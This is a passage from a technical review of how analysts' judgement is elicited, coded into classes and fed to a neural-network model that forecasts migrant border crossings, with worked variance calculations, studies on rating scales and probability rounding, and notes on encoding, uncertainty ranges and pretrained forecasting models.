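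A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the effect of private information on monthly crossings has a standard deviation of 50, which is also the typical error of a forecast that ignores this information. The analyst makes one random error in using public information (the data the algorithm also has) and another in using private information. The algorithm weights the analyst's answer according to the typical size of these errors. The last two columns give the typical error of the final forecast.

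| Analyst's error with public information | Analyst's error with private information | Final error, direct forecast | Final error, adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| 40 | 20 | 33.3 | 18.6 |
| 80 | 20 | 42.8 | 18.6 |
| 40 | 100 | 45.4 | 44.7 |

Asking for the adjustment helps most when the analyst is bad at reading the data and good at judging the news. When the analyst's judgement of the news is itself very noisy, neither answer helps much, so the choice of question hardly matters. Ibrahim and colleagues prove the same pattern for their own stylised models, in which the advantage of the adjustment grows with the random error in using public information and shrinks with the random error in using private information. Controlled experiments with students and with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, supported these predictions. Ibrahim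 and colleagues also point out that a person's forecast can improve an algorithm even if it is less accurate than the algorithm's own.

Students and online workers are not migration analysts, however. An experiment can also make it unusually clear what information the algorithm uses, whereas experts in practice may not know. Expert input could plausibly help in hospitals, because a surgeon may know things about a patient that are missing from the data. *Is Expert Input Valuable?* (2019) used a hospital's records to compare predictions of how long operations take based on physicians' forecasts, data alone, and both. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) describes the later proposal as giving such an algorithm the human adjustment instead of the direct forecast.

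The question might suit the JRC model because the model has so few other inputs. Anything an analyst knows about a war or a coastguard is information the model lacks, unless its effects have already appeared in the counts. The analyst can answer without seeing the model's forecast, so the team could still record the judgement first, as Armstrong and Collopy suggest.

The JRC lacks a record of past adjustments to train on. It could perhaps get around this as it does now, by working backwards from outcomes. The team would run a model without the class covariate on past periods, note how far off each forecast was, and sort the errors into classes such as "far too low" and "about right". Analysts would then say which class they expect the next error to fall into. Nobody seems to have tried this on border crossings, and it would have the same weakness as the present classes, because the model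 would learn from labels that are never wrong.

Even a well-worded question can't make people good at using private information. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews laboratory studies in which participants got extra information, such as temperatures, to help them forecast a series. Participants noticed how well the temperatures predicted the series but did not use them optimally, and did not give them more weight with experience. In one experiment, business students did better with rumours, making good use of correct ones and soon spotting false ones, although after receiving false rumours they distrusted correct ones for a while.

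Another approach lets people answer however they like, then uses statistics to separate what they know from what the algorithm already knows. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) groups together cases that look the same to an algorithm. If experts' predictions vary with the outcomes within such a group, the experts must know something that the algorithm doesn't. The paper proves that a simple regression of outcomes on the experts' predictions, fitted separately within each group, is enough to capture this. The result extends to free text such as a physician's notes, so in principle nobody would have to sort analysts' words into classes by hand. But the method needs many past cases with both words and outcomes, and a team that makes one forecast a year for five routes would take a long time to collect them.

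### Combining several analysts

Asking more than one analyst is usually worth the effort, because some of their errors cancel out. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, 208 academic experts forecast the outcomes of 15 variants of an experiment. Their average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than the forecasts of 96% of the experts.

Errors that the analysts share don't cancel out, though. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) notes that the bias from shared information stays the same however many people join the group. Suppose each analyst's forecast has an error of 30 from shared sources and an independent error of 40. One analyst is then typically off by 50, the average of four by 36, and the average of a hundred by just over 30. Migration analysts who rely on the same Frontex figures and diplomatic reports are probably in this position, and a fifth or sixth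 analyst would add little unless they had different sources.

One remedy is to also ask each analyst what their peers will forecast. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes how Palley and Soll use the answers in a method they call pivoting. Say that analysts forecast 250 crossings on average but expect their colleagues to say 220. Each has private reasons for a higher figure and assumes that the others are closer to what everyone already knows. Averaging the forecasts counts the common knowledge again for every analyst, so the private reasons get too little weight. A simple correction adds the difference of 30 to the average, for a forecast of 280.

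Averaging classes can also hide disagreement. If two analysts say 0 and two say 1, the average is 0.5, the same as if all four had expected an intermediate month. On the first invented border, the forecast would be 190 crossings, which none of the four expects. A majority vote would tie here, and in a group of five split three to two, it would discard the views of two analysts. The team could instead run the model once with each class and report both forecasts, 100 and 280, with the reasons for each. *A new metric of consensus for Likert scales* measures agreement among respondents separately from the direction of their answers. A forecasting team could do the same by recording how far its analysts agreed alongside the class it chose.

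### Keeping a dated record

A published forecast is usually the sum of a model's forecast and someone's judgement, and outsiders see only the total. Franses (2021), in *Modeling Judgment in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, argues that this makes it impossible to learn from mistakes. In June 2008, a panel of professional forecasters predicted, on average, that the US economy would grow by 1.7% in 2009, but it shrank by 2.8%. Nobody can now tell whether their models, their adjustments or both were wrong. Even the institutions that make the forecasts may not know. When Franses and colleagues wanted to study the Dutch government's economic forecasting bureau, it had not kept its old model forecasts, so they had to rerun the earlier models. They found that the bureau's experts had adjusted every forecast.

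Franses proposes that forecasters apply judgement by a stated rule. In an example covering 52 African countries, a simple model forecasts each country's economic growth from its own past growth. Information from the other countries changes the forecast only when it is unusually strong, by more than 1.5 standard deviations. The forecaster reports this threshold with every forecast, so anyone can reproduce the result and see which part went wrong.

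Anyone with the model and the class covariate can reproduce the forecast. To learn from errors, the JRC team would also need to record the analysts' original words, the date, who chose the class, and the thresholds in force at the time, because the thresholds change as new data come in. Suppose the forecast for July was 500 crossings and the count was 1,000. If the team had set the class to 1 and July turned out to be in class 1, the error came from the model. If the team had set it to 0.5, they could check the notes to see whether the analyst had expected an intermediate month or the person who chose the class had misread a warning.

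A record would also show whether the analysts have private information. Franses says that a good adjustment should be unpredictable from the information already in the model, since anything predictable could have gone into the model. In practice, forecasters' adjustments are often predictable. If a simple rule based on recent counts could reproduce the analysts' classes, the interviews would add little.

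Over time, the record could let a model learn how reliable the analysts are. It would grow slowly, because two half-year classes on each of five routes make only ten entries a year. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test a faster way to get training data, in which experts' judgement and a model from one domain together generate examples for a population the model has not seen. Nobody can fill in the missing years by asking analysts now what they would have expected in early 2015, because they know what happened next.

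## How many classes to use

Bosco and colleagues chose three classes to simplify the analysts' task. An analyst who can't decide between 500 and 650 crossings may still be sure that July will be neither quiet nor extreme, and two analysts are more likely to give the same answer when they have only three choices. But analysts who give the same answer can still expect very different numbers. On the invented route with July thresholds of 358 and 716, an analyst who expects 400 crossings and one who expects 700 will both answer 0.5.

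With more classes, analysts could pass on more of what they know, but each class would contain fewer past months for the model to learn from. With unlimited classes, the covariate would be the count itself divided by a constant, so the model would have almost nothing to learn and the analyst would again be supplying a number of crossings.

### What a correct class leaves out

Suppose the analyst always picks the right class and the model has no other information. The best forecast is then the average of that class, and the errors come from the spread of values within it. One can measure how much information the classes keep by replacing every value with its class average and calculating what share of the original variance remains.

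Cox (1957) asked how to condense observations into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible, and made recommendations for normally distributed values. Eubank (1982), in *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation*, points out that minimising Cox's loss amounts to minimising the variance within the groups, and that survey statisticians solve the same problem when they divide a population into strata. Chakraborty, Roychowdhury and Sifuentes (2018), in *High Precision Numerical Computation of Principal Points For Univariate Distributions*, computed the smallest possible loss for several distributions. Their results imply these shares of variance kept:

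| Classes | Normal distribution | Exponential distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 81% | 82% |
| 4 | 88% | 89% |
| 5 | 92% | 93% |
| 7 | 96% | 96% |

Adding a third class reduces the loss by 17 percentage points, while going from five classes to seven reduces it by only three or four. According to Eubank, when there are many classes, the loss is roughly inversely proportional to the square of their number, so doubling the classes cuts it to about a quarter. This is roughly true even with few classes, since going from four to eight for a normal variable reduces the loss from 11.8% to 3.5%.

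These percentages make coarse scales look better than they are, because variance is in squared units. With three classes and a normal variable, the typical error is still √0.19, or 44% of the standard deviation. With five classes it is 28%.

### The open-ended top class

The JRC's thresholds are not quite optimal, but the resulting loss of accuracy is easy to calculate for an exponential distribution. If we measure the counts in units of their standard deviation s, the thresholds are 1 and 2 and the total variance is 1. Values in class 0 have a mean of 0.42 and a variance of 0.079.

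The other two classes follow from a special property of the exponential distribution. Above any threshold, the excess over that threshold has the same distribution as the original values. Class 0.5 is therefore a copy of class 0 moved up by 1, with the same variance of 0.079. Class 1 has no upper limit, so it is a copy of the whole distribution moved up by 2, with an average of 3 and a variance of 1. Weighting each variance by the share of months in the class gives the variance that remains:

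0.632 × 0.079 + 0.233 × 0.079 + 0.135 × 1 = 0.050 + 0.018 + 0.135 ≈ 0.20

If each month's class is known correctly, three classes keep about 80% of the variance. Two thirds of the lost variance comes from the highest class, although it contains only 14% of the months.

If s is 358 crossings, the typical error is about 100 in either of the lower classes and 358 in the highest. An analyst who correctly puts July in class 1 has said that it will be very busy, but the count is still as uncertain as it was for an average July before the analyst's input. Errors also matter most in these very busy months, since a government that prepares for 1,074 arrivals, the class average, may get 1,800.

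The best three-class grouping would put the lower threshold at 1.02s, almost exactly where the JRC puts it, and the upper one at 2.6s. It would keep 82% of the variance, up from 80%, but on a route with 182 months of data, it would cut the expected number of examples in the highest class from about 25 to 13. The JRC's choice seems sensible, given how little data the neural network has. Dividing the months into equal thirds would be much worse, because the highest class would contain a third of all months and still have a variance of 1. This would keep only 65% of the variance, no more than the best two-class scale.

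Sorting forecasts into classes may lose more variance on real routes than an exponential distribution suggests. Chakraborty and colleagues also give results for a distribution with rarer but much larger peaks, a version of the beta distribution of the second kind. Its mean is 0.58 times its standard deviation, which is typical of the West African route, where the ratio ranges from 0.47 to 0.65 depending on the month. Thresholds at s and 2s keep only 57% of this distribution's variance, and 85% of the loss is in the highest class. Fifteen years of data are too few to tell whether the West African route has such a long tail, but its recent record counts make that plausible.

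### When the analyst is unsure

All these losses assume an analyst who knows the right class. A less certain analyst has less information to lose.

Suppose the analyst has an impression, p, of how busy the coming period will be. Suppose also that p and the outcome are jointly normal with correlation r, and that both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A correlation of 1 means perfect foresight, and 0 means that the impression is worthless. The average outcome for a given p is r × p, so an exact report of p would explain r² of the variance in outcomes.

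Now suppose the analyst reports only a class. The average outcome within a class is r times the average impression in that class, so the variance of these averages is r² times the variance that the classes keep. For three classes and r = 0.6, that makes

0.6² × 0.81 = 0.29

or 29% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 36% for an unlimited scale. The next table shows how the cost of using three classes depends on the analyst. It gives the typical error as a fraction of the outcome's standard deviation.

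| Correlation r | Explained, unlimited scale | Explained, three classes | Typical error, unlimited scale | Typical error, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 7% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 29% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 66% | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 100% | 81% | 0 | 0.44 |

Using three classes instead of an unlimited scale makes the typical error about 5% larger at r = 0.6 and 35% larger at r = 0.9. A team with mediocre analysts would gain more from better analysts than from a finer scale. An analyst with r = 0.67 and only three classes explains as much of the variance as one with r = 0.6 and an unlimited scale.

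Border crossings are far from normally distributed, so these figures are approximate. The calculation also assumes that the model weights the analysts' classes according to their accuracy, which a model trained on classes derived from outcomes cannot learn. It further assumes that analysts choose the outer classes as often as those outcomes occur, whereas analysts who know how unreliable their impressions are would choose them less often. With r = 0.6, a strong impression of a busy month justifies only a moderately high best guess, which will often fall in the middle class. If analysts always report the class that contains their best guess, the share explained drops from 29% to about 26%.

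### Experiments with rating scales

Three classes may help analysts less than they seem to. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, most of them students at the University of Leicester, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated the same five aspects of the service, such as promptness, on eleven scales presented in random order. Ten of the scales had 2 to 11 points, and on the other they wrote a number from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again.

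The respondents also rated the scales themselves from 0 to 100. The table gives these ratings for some of the scales, along with the correlation between people's answers on the two occasions.

| Points on the scale | Correlation between occasions | Easy to use | Quick to use | Allowed me to express my feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 79 | 87 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 81 | 87 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 84 | 85 | 64 |
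| 7 | 0.93 | 82 | 84 | 69 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 83 | 83 | 76 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 74 | 71 | 79 |

Respondents found the three-point scale quick to use, but no easier than scales with five, seven or ten points. It was also the least consistent over time, and the worst at separating people with a high overall opinion of the service from people with a low one. Preston and Colman recommend seven, nine or ten points in general, but accept that five or even three may be better when respondents are short of time. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories*, recommend between four and seven. They found little gain beyond seven, and warn against offering more options than people can tell apart because this can introduce new errors.

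Preston and Colman, however, cite a 1971 study by Matell and Jacoby which found that two or three points could be enough, and several others in which reliability hardly depended on the number. They also cite a simulation in which agreement between raters improved up to seven categories and then levelled off, even with a hundred. This is consistent with the idea that a coarse scale is easier to agree on. With three classes, raters will give identical answers more often, but a measure of reliability also takes account of how well the answers distinguish one case from another.

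These experiments aren't conclusive for migration analysts. An analyst has to guess what will happen next summer, while a diner is rating service already received, and the calculation for unsure analysts suggests that fine distinctions are less useful when people are guessing. Preston and Colman also labelled only the ends of their scales, "very poor" and "very good", so the middle of their three-point scale was undefined, while the JRC's classes have exact thresholds. Still, the experiments provide little evidence that people find three options easier than five.

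### Rounding probability forecasts

A better comparison comes from forecasts of political events. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) used data from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They gave their answers as percentages.

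Friedman and colleagues then made the forecasts coarser by dividing the scale from 0 to 100% into two, three or seven equal bins and replacing each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With three bins, any forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They compared the accuracy of the original and rounded forecasts using the Brier score, for which lower is better. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not.

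The table shows how much rounding raised the score on the average question, with the median question in parentheses.

| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained, working in groups | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

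The "superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers each year. As the calculation for normal variables would suggest, the best forecasters lost the most from rounding. Their percentage losses are huge partly because their scores were already close to zero. If someone says 95% and the event happens, the score is 0.0025. Rounding the forecast to 83.3% raises the score to 0.028, eleven times as high, although both forecasts were quite good.

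Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many bins each person could use, meaning the smallest number at which rounding did no statistically detectable harm. The average superforecaster could use 11.3. Their regression gives about three for an otherwise average man who was not a superforecaster, had no training and worked alone. An hour of training in probability added 0.7 bins and working in a team added 0.4, while education and numeracy made no significant difference. These figures are probably too low, because small losses are hard to detect when someone has made few forecasts.

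Three classes might therefore suit an untrained analyst, but would lose some of what a good one knows. The JRC's analysts are experienced and exchange views with other institutions, which makes them more like the trained groups. But the tournament forecasts looked only 76 days ahead on average, while the JRC forecasts a whole year ahead. Friedman and colleagues found returns to precision at every horizon they examined, but their data contain no forecasts over several years. They also rounded the answers afterwards rather than asking people to use a coarse scale, so the study can't show whether people think differently when they have fewer options.

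Coarse scales can occasionally help by limiting overconfident forecasts. When Friedman and colleagues rounded only the forecasts in the outermost of the seven bins, the median score for all forecasters improved by 0.5%, although the average score got worse. A scale with a moderate maximum reduces the error from an analyst who predicts disaster too readily, but for border crossings it would also understate the forecast of an analyst who correctly expects a record year.

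People often use a coarser scale when they can choose. In the tournament, 49% of the forecasts were multiples of ten and 25% were other multiples of five. Clements (2021), in *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters*, found clear rounding in US professional forecasters' probabilities of an economic decline, but only modest rounding in their forecasts of inflation and unemployment. There was little sign that they rounded these forecasts more when they felt less certain, so a round number does not necessarily mean that an analyst is unsure.

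### Between three classes and a number

Analysts could also answer on a continuous scale, which is more precise than three fixed classes but doesn't require an exact count. The JRC model already accepts values between the classes, so 0, 0.5 and 1 can serve as named reference points. On the invented route, the three classes have average July counts of 167, 500 and 1,000. An analyst who expects a July between the one with 600 crossings and the one with 900 could answer 0.75, and a model that interpolates linearly would forecast 750. With only three possible answers, the forecast would be either 500 or 1,000.

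For an exponential distribution, adding 0.25 and 0.75 to the scale would raise the share of variance kept from 80% to about 86%, assuming that the analyst always picks the best value and the model interpolates between the class averages. On three of the five routes in the JRC's test, six-month averages of the classes gave smaller errors than the same averages rounded to 0, 0.5 or 1. In-between values also need no new training labels, so no class loses examples. But nobody has defined these values, so one analyst may choose 0.75 where another would choose 0.6.

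Another option is to divide the highest class, where most of the loss is. If class 1 stopped at 3s and a new "extreme" class began there, the four classes would keep 87% of the variance of an exponential distribution. That is slightly more than adding two values lower down would keep, and more than the 83% from splitting the lowest class in half. In the distribution with larger peaks, the extra class would raise the share from 57% to 66%.

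The difficulty with adding a class is finding enough examples. A route with 182 months of exponentially distributed data would have about nine months above three standard deviations. On the Eastern Mediterranean, where a single episode seems to dominate, the extra class might not help at all. A single peak alongside 13 near-empty years is 3.7 times the standard deviation, so the new class would take the months previously in class 1 and leave that class almost empty. The JRC can already enter values above 1 for unprecedented levels, but the model then has to extrapolate, whereas an extra class would include at least a few real months.

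Analysts could also give a probability for each class. Suppose one analyst thinks that July will probably be middling and gives the three classes 20%, 60% and 20%. Another expects a border agreement either to hold or to collapse, and gives 50%, 0% and 50%. Both sets of probabilities average out at a class of 0.5, so a single value would produce the same forecast of 500 for both. If the team instead runs the model once for each class and weights the results, the averages are

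0.2 × 167 + 0.6 × 500 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 533

0.5 × 167 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 583

The averages differ by only 50 crossings, but the second analyst considers a quiet month and a very busy one equally likely, with almost no chance of anything near 583. A government might prepare for either outcome by arranging emergency capacity it can cancel.

Bosco and colleagues do not test asking analysts for a probability for each of the three classes. For two half-years and five routes, analysts would have to make 20 judgements instead of ten, because three probabilities that add up to 100% take two separate judgements. The probabilities needn't be very precise, because rounding to seven levels only slightly reduced the accuracy of ordinary tournament forecasters. Probabilities would also let researchers score the analysts separately from the model, by comparing the probability the analysts gave each class with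 how often that class occurred.

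## How the model uses the class to produce a forecast

After the JRC team has chosen a class for each of the next twelve months, a small neural network calculates the number of crossings in each month from the date and the class. A hundred versions of the network do this, and the team combines their outputs into a minimum and a maximum for the year.

### What goes in

The network has four inputs: the year, the class and two numbers for the month. If the months simply ran from 1 to 12, December and January would be eleven steps apart. Bosco and colleagues instead place the months around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and give the network each month's coordinates:

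sin(2π × month ÷ 12) and cos(2π × month ÷ 12)

December is at (0, 1) and January at (0.50, 0.87). The distance between them is 0.52, the same as between June and July.

The network learns to reproduce past counts during training but doesn't take them as inputs. When it forecasts next July, it doesn't use last July's count or the latest one. One advantage is that a forecast 15 months ahead takes the same calculation as a forecast for next month. But if crossings have been rising for three months, the forecast reflects the rise only if retraining picks it up or the analysts raise the class.

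The class therefore has to convey almost everything that makes the coming year unusual. The year input can account for slower changes, such as the rise on the West African route. However, the year to be forecast is usually later than any in the training data, so the network has to extrapolate whichever class is chosen.

### The network and its training

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each one multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the sum through a curve known as an activation function. A common choice is the S-shaped curve

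S(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

which rises from 0 to 1. A single neuron can reproduce the second invented route's July averages of 167, 500 and 1,000 for the three classes:

forecast = 1,500 × S(2.77 × class − 2.08)

For class 0.5 the sum is about −0.69, the curve gives one third, and the forecast is 500.

On this route, moving from class 0 to class 1 adds 833 crossings in July but only 83 in January. It takes several neurons to make the effect of the class depend on the month like this. The JRC uses a multilayer perceptron, in which the inputs feed one or more layers of "hidden" neurons, whose results feed the output. In theory, a large enough network of this kind can reproduce almost any relationship between inputs and output.

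A large network can also memorise the peculiarities of individual months. With one hidden layer of five neurons, the network would have 31 weights and constants, and on most routes the first test model had only 145 months of training data. Bosco and colleagues chose the number of neurons and the activation functions by cross-validation, repeatedly training the network on part of the past data and measuring its errors on the rest.

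Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce the squared errors. The JRC uses the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, which calculates each step as

change in weights = (JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹ Jᵀe

Here e is the list of current errors, J contains the rate at which each forecast changes with each weight, I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ makes the step smaller. For example, a model might have one weight, with forecast = 100 + w × class, and be fitted to a single past month in class 1 with 280 crossings. If w starts at 0, the error is 180, J is 1, and the change in w is 180 ÷ (1 + λ). With λ = 0, w reaches the correct value of 180 in one step, while with λ = 9 it rises by only 18. Long steps are efficient when forecasts change almost linearly with the weights, but they can increase the error when the relationship is curved. The algorithm therefore lowers λ after a step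 that reduces the error and raises it after one that doesn't.

Cross-validation is the main protection against overfitting. Bosco and colleagues credit this algorithm with minimising overfitting, but it only searches for a close fit to the training data.

Networks that start from different random weights can fit the past about equally well and still disagree about the future. To choose among them, the JRC team uses a simplified version of SIEVE, a technique developed for managing water resources (de Rigo, Castelletti and colleagues, 2005, *A Selective Improvement Technique for Fastening Neuro-Dynamic Programming*). SIEVE trains many candidates briefly, keeps the best, trains those for longer, and repeats. The full version also creates new candidates close to the survivors in each round, which the team skips to save computing time. The team keeps 100 networks.

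### From 100 networks to a range

Each network forecasts each of the twelve months. For every month, the team discards the outputs below the 10th percentile and above the 90th, which leaves about 80. It then builds an artificial year by drawing one of the remaining values at random for each month and adding up the twelve. The team repeats this 10,000 times and uses the smallest and largest totals as the published range.

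Networks tend to disagree most where they have few examples to learn from, so the range of their forecasts partly reflects how well the past data determine the forecast. But all 100 networks receive the same class, so if the team enters 0 for July, they will all forecast a quiet July, however unsure the analyst was. To include that doubt, the team would have to run the model with more than one class.

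The range also leaves out the ordinary variation of the counts around the forecast. On the first invented border, normal months had between 90 and 110 crossings. A hundred well-trained networks would all forecast about 100 a month, so the whole range for the year would lie very close to 1,200. Real totals would still vary from year to year, with a standard deviation of about 24, even if nothing at the border changed. A longer record would bring the networks closer together and narrow the range without making crossings easier to predict. The omission matters most in the highest class, where counts vary the most.

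Drawing each month separately narrows the range too. A network that forecasts a very busy January in class 1 will probably forecast a very busy July as well. Suppose the networks' outputs for each month have a standard deviation of 100. If the months are independent, the twelve-month total has a standard deviation of

√12 × 100 = 346

If a network that is 100 above the others in one month is 100 above them in every month, it is

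12 × 100 = 1,200

If the months have correlation r with each other, the figure is 100 × √(12 × (1 + 11r)), which is 883 when r is 0.5. The JRC's artificial years combine a January from one network with a February from another, so their months behave as if they were independent, whatever the true correlation is.

The other two steps have opposite effects on the width of the range. If the outputs are normally distributed, discarding the outer fifth reduces the standard deviation of the monthly outputs from 100 to 66 and that of the artificial totals from 346 to 229. Taking the minimum and maximum then widens the range to about 850 either side of the centre. That figure depends on how many artificial years the computer draws. It would be about 570 with 100 years and about 1,040 with a million. The published range therefore has no particular probability of containing the true total.

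Resampling can't add variation that the networks' outputs never contained, though Bosco and colleagues argue that it gives a more comprehensive view of uncertainty than percentiles alone. It would be better to add up each network's twelve months first, then take percentiles of the 100 totals. If the months move together perfectly, the middle 80% of those totals extends about 1,540 either side of the centre, much further than the JRC's range. The team could then account for ordinary variation by adding errors from past years that the networks had not trained on.

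### One number or several columns

The JRC gives the class to the network as a single number. Two common alternatives use several columns of zeros and ones. One-hot encoding gives each class its own column. Cumulative encoding uses one column to show whether the class is at least 0.5 and another to show whether it is 1.

| Class | One number | Yes/no columns | Cumulative columns |
|---|---|---|---|
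| 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The differences are easiest to see in a linear model of the ten invented Julys. The next table shows its forecasts, including those for two values that don't occur in the training data.

| Encoding | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 156 | 319 | 563 | 969 | 1,131 |
| Yes/no columns | 167 | none | 500 | 1,000 | none |
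| Cumulative columns | 167 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

If the class is encoded as one number, a linear model's forecast has to change by the same amount from each class to the next, here 406 crossings, although the class averages are 333 and 500 apart. A neural network can fit a curve, so its steps can differ in size. It accepts any input value, but its training data contain only three.

Yes/no columns impose no spacing or even order on the classes. Each class gets its own average, which is risky with few examples. On the Eastern Mediterranean route, where the middle class has only six months, the model could easily forecast more crossings for class 0.5 than for class 1. There is also no column for 0.2. The team could enter 0.6 in the first column and 0.4 in the second, but a neural network's training data would contain no such month. A value of 1.2 would require a negative entry.

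Cumulative columns keep the classes in order without fixing the spacing between them. Their coefficients are the steps in the forecast from one class to the next, 333 and 500, and the modeller can require both to be positive so that a higher class never lowers the forecast. A class of 0.2 is two fifths of the way up the first step, so the modeller enters it as 0.4 and 0. A class of 1.2 becomes 1 and 1.4, which extends the top step by two fifths. For a linear model with a class covariate, this encoding seems the best of the three.

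The choice of encoding can matter a lot. Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026), in *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, gave four pretrained models the same calendar information in seven encodings and tested them on nine datasets. Within a single model, changing the encoding changed the error by up to 9.9% on ordinary days and 83% on holidays. For Chronos-2, yes/no columns were the worst encoding on holidays and barely better than no calendar information. However, that encoding used 32 columns, and the class would need only three.

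Chronos-2 did best with target encoding, which replaces each category with the series' average value in that category. On the invented route, the July classes would become 167, 500 and 1,000, so the inputs would already be correctly spaced. But each calendar month would need its own averages, and with about 15 years of data, many of those averages would be based on only one or two months.

### Values above 1

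A value above 1 is meant to make the model forecast more crossings than is usual for the highest class. Whether it does depends on the type of model.

A decision tree forecasts by applying a series of yes/no tests, such as whether the class is above 0.75, and returning the average value for past months with the same results. The training data contain no class above 1, so no test separates a month with class 1.2 from one with class 1, and the tree forecasts 1,000 for both. Random forests and boosted trees, which combine many trees, have the same limitation. Trees also ignore small differences between the classes, so 0.2 would usually have the same effect as 0.

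A neural network will usually return a different figure for 1.2, but the training data don't determine what it should be. The theorem that a network can reproduce almost any relationship applies only within a limited range of inputs. The single neuron from earlier and the curve

forecast = 166.7 + 500 × class + 333.3 × class²

both match the three July averages. Beyond class 1 they separate:

| Class | Single neuron | Curve |
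|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.2 | 1,165 | 1,247 |
| 1.5 | 1,333 | 1,667 |
| 2 | 1,455 | 2,500 |

The neuron levels off and can never forecast more than 1,500, while the curve rises ever faster. The past data give no reason to prefer either one. At 1.2 the two are still fairly close, which is a reason to keep extrapolation modest.

For the West African route, where recent counts were far above anything in the training data, the JRC team repeated the test with six-month average classes but raised the maximum from 1 to 1.2. The forecast ranges then contained the true total in 26 of the 32 test periods, up from 20, including almost all those from January 2023 onwards.

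This shows that the network responded in the right direction and by a useful amount. But Bosco and colleagues chose the higher maximum because they knew that the forecasts for those periods had been too low. A forecaster in January 2023 would have had to foresee the record and choose 1.2 over 1.1 or 1.5, even though the threshold rule does not define a class of 1.2. In practice, the team would probably try several values and keep the one that produced a plausible count. To do that, they would have to estimate the number of crossings themselves, which the class was supposed to make unnecessary.

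Broader tests suggest that extrapolating from covariates is unreliable in general. For *WhatIf-Bench*, Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) used simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks to create series that respond to covariates in known ways. Each model received a history of changes in the covariates and then forecast the effect of one more change, which either repeated an earlier one or went beyond the range in the history. The table shows skill, the percentage by which a model's error was lower than that of a forecast that repeats the last value.

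| Model | Values seen before | Values beyond the range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, a language model given the data as text | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| TS-ICL, a pretrained forecasting model | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| XGBoost, a set of boosted decision trees | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | 49.0% | −6.7% |

XGBoost's drop is expected because tree models can't extrapolate. Linear regression can, but it did even worse, and many of the simulated relationships were nonlinear. Skill beyond the training range also fell as more covariates changed at once, with Claude dropping from 75% with one covariate to 19% with five. The JRC model may have the same problem, since both the year and a class of 1.2 can lie outside its training data.

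*CovNovBench* (Pan, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for six pretrained models, including Chronos-2. Errors were higher with unfamiliar covariate values in 52 of 54 comparisons. In one dataset, which uses flow at upstream gauges on German rivers to forecast flow downstream, every model's error grew as the upstream values moved further outside their past range.

### Using the class in current forecasting models

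A team starting today could use a pretrained model such as Amazon's Chronos-2 instead of training its own network. Chronos-2 can use a series and its covariates without further training. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Chronos-2*, explain how it handles covariates with known future values. The user would supply the past counts, the past classes and the future classes. The model fills the unknown future counts with zeros and adds a mask, a row of ones and zeros that marks which values are real. It then estimates the relationship between class and count from the supplied history, using patterns over time within each series and links between the series.

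Before that, Chronos-2 rescales each series by subtracting its past mean, dividing by its past standard deviation and applying sinh⁻¹, which compresses extreme values. In the ten invented Julys, the class has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so a class of 1 becomes 1.33 and 1.2 becomes 1.55. The two classes therefore remain distinct, although that doesn't guarantee a sensible response from the model. If the user enters the classes as words, such as "stable" and "unstable", Chronos-2 converts them to numbers, using target encoding when there is only one series to forecast. Entering numbers is better here because it allows the user to enter values like 0.2 and 1.2.

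Chronos-2 has two advantages over the JRC network. It uses recent counts, so it can respond to a rise that has already begun. It also produces 21 quantiles for each month, from the 1st percentile to the 99th, which are meant to include ordinary variation. These quantiles still depend on the class being right. It is also hard to get a yearly range from them, because adding up the 90th percentiles of twelve months gives the 90th percentile of the year only if the monthly counts rise and fall together perfectly.

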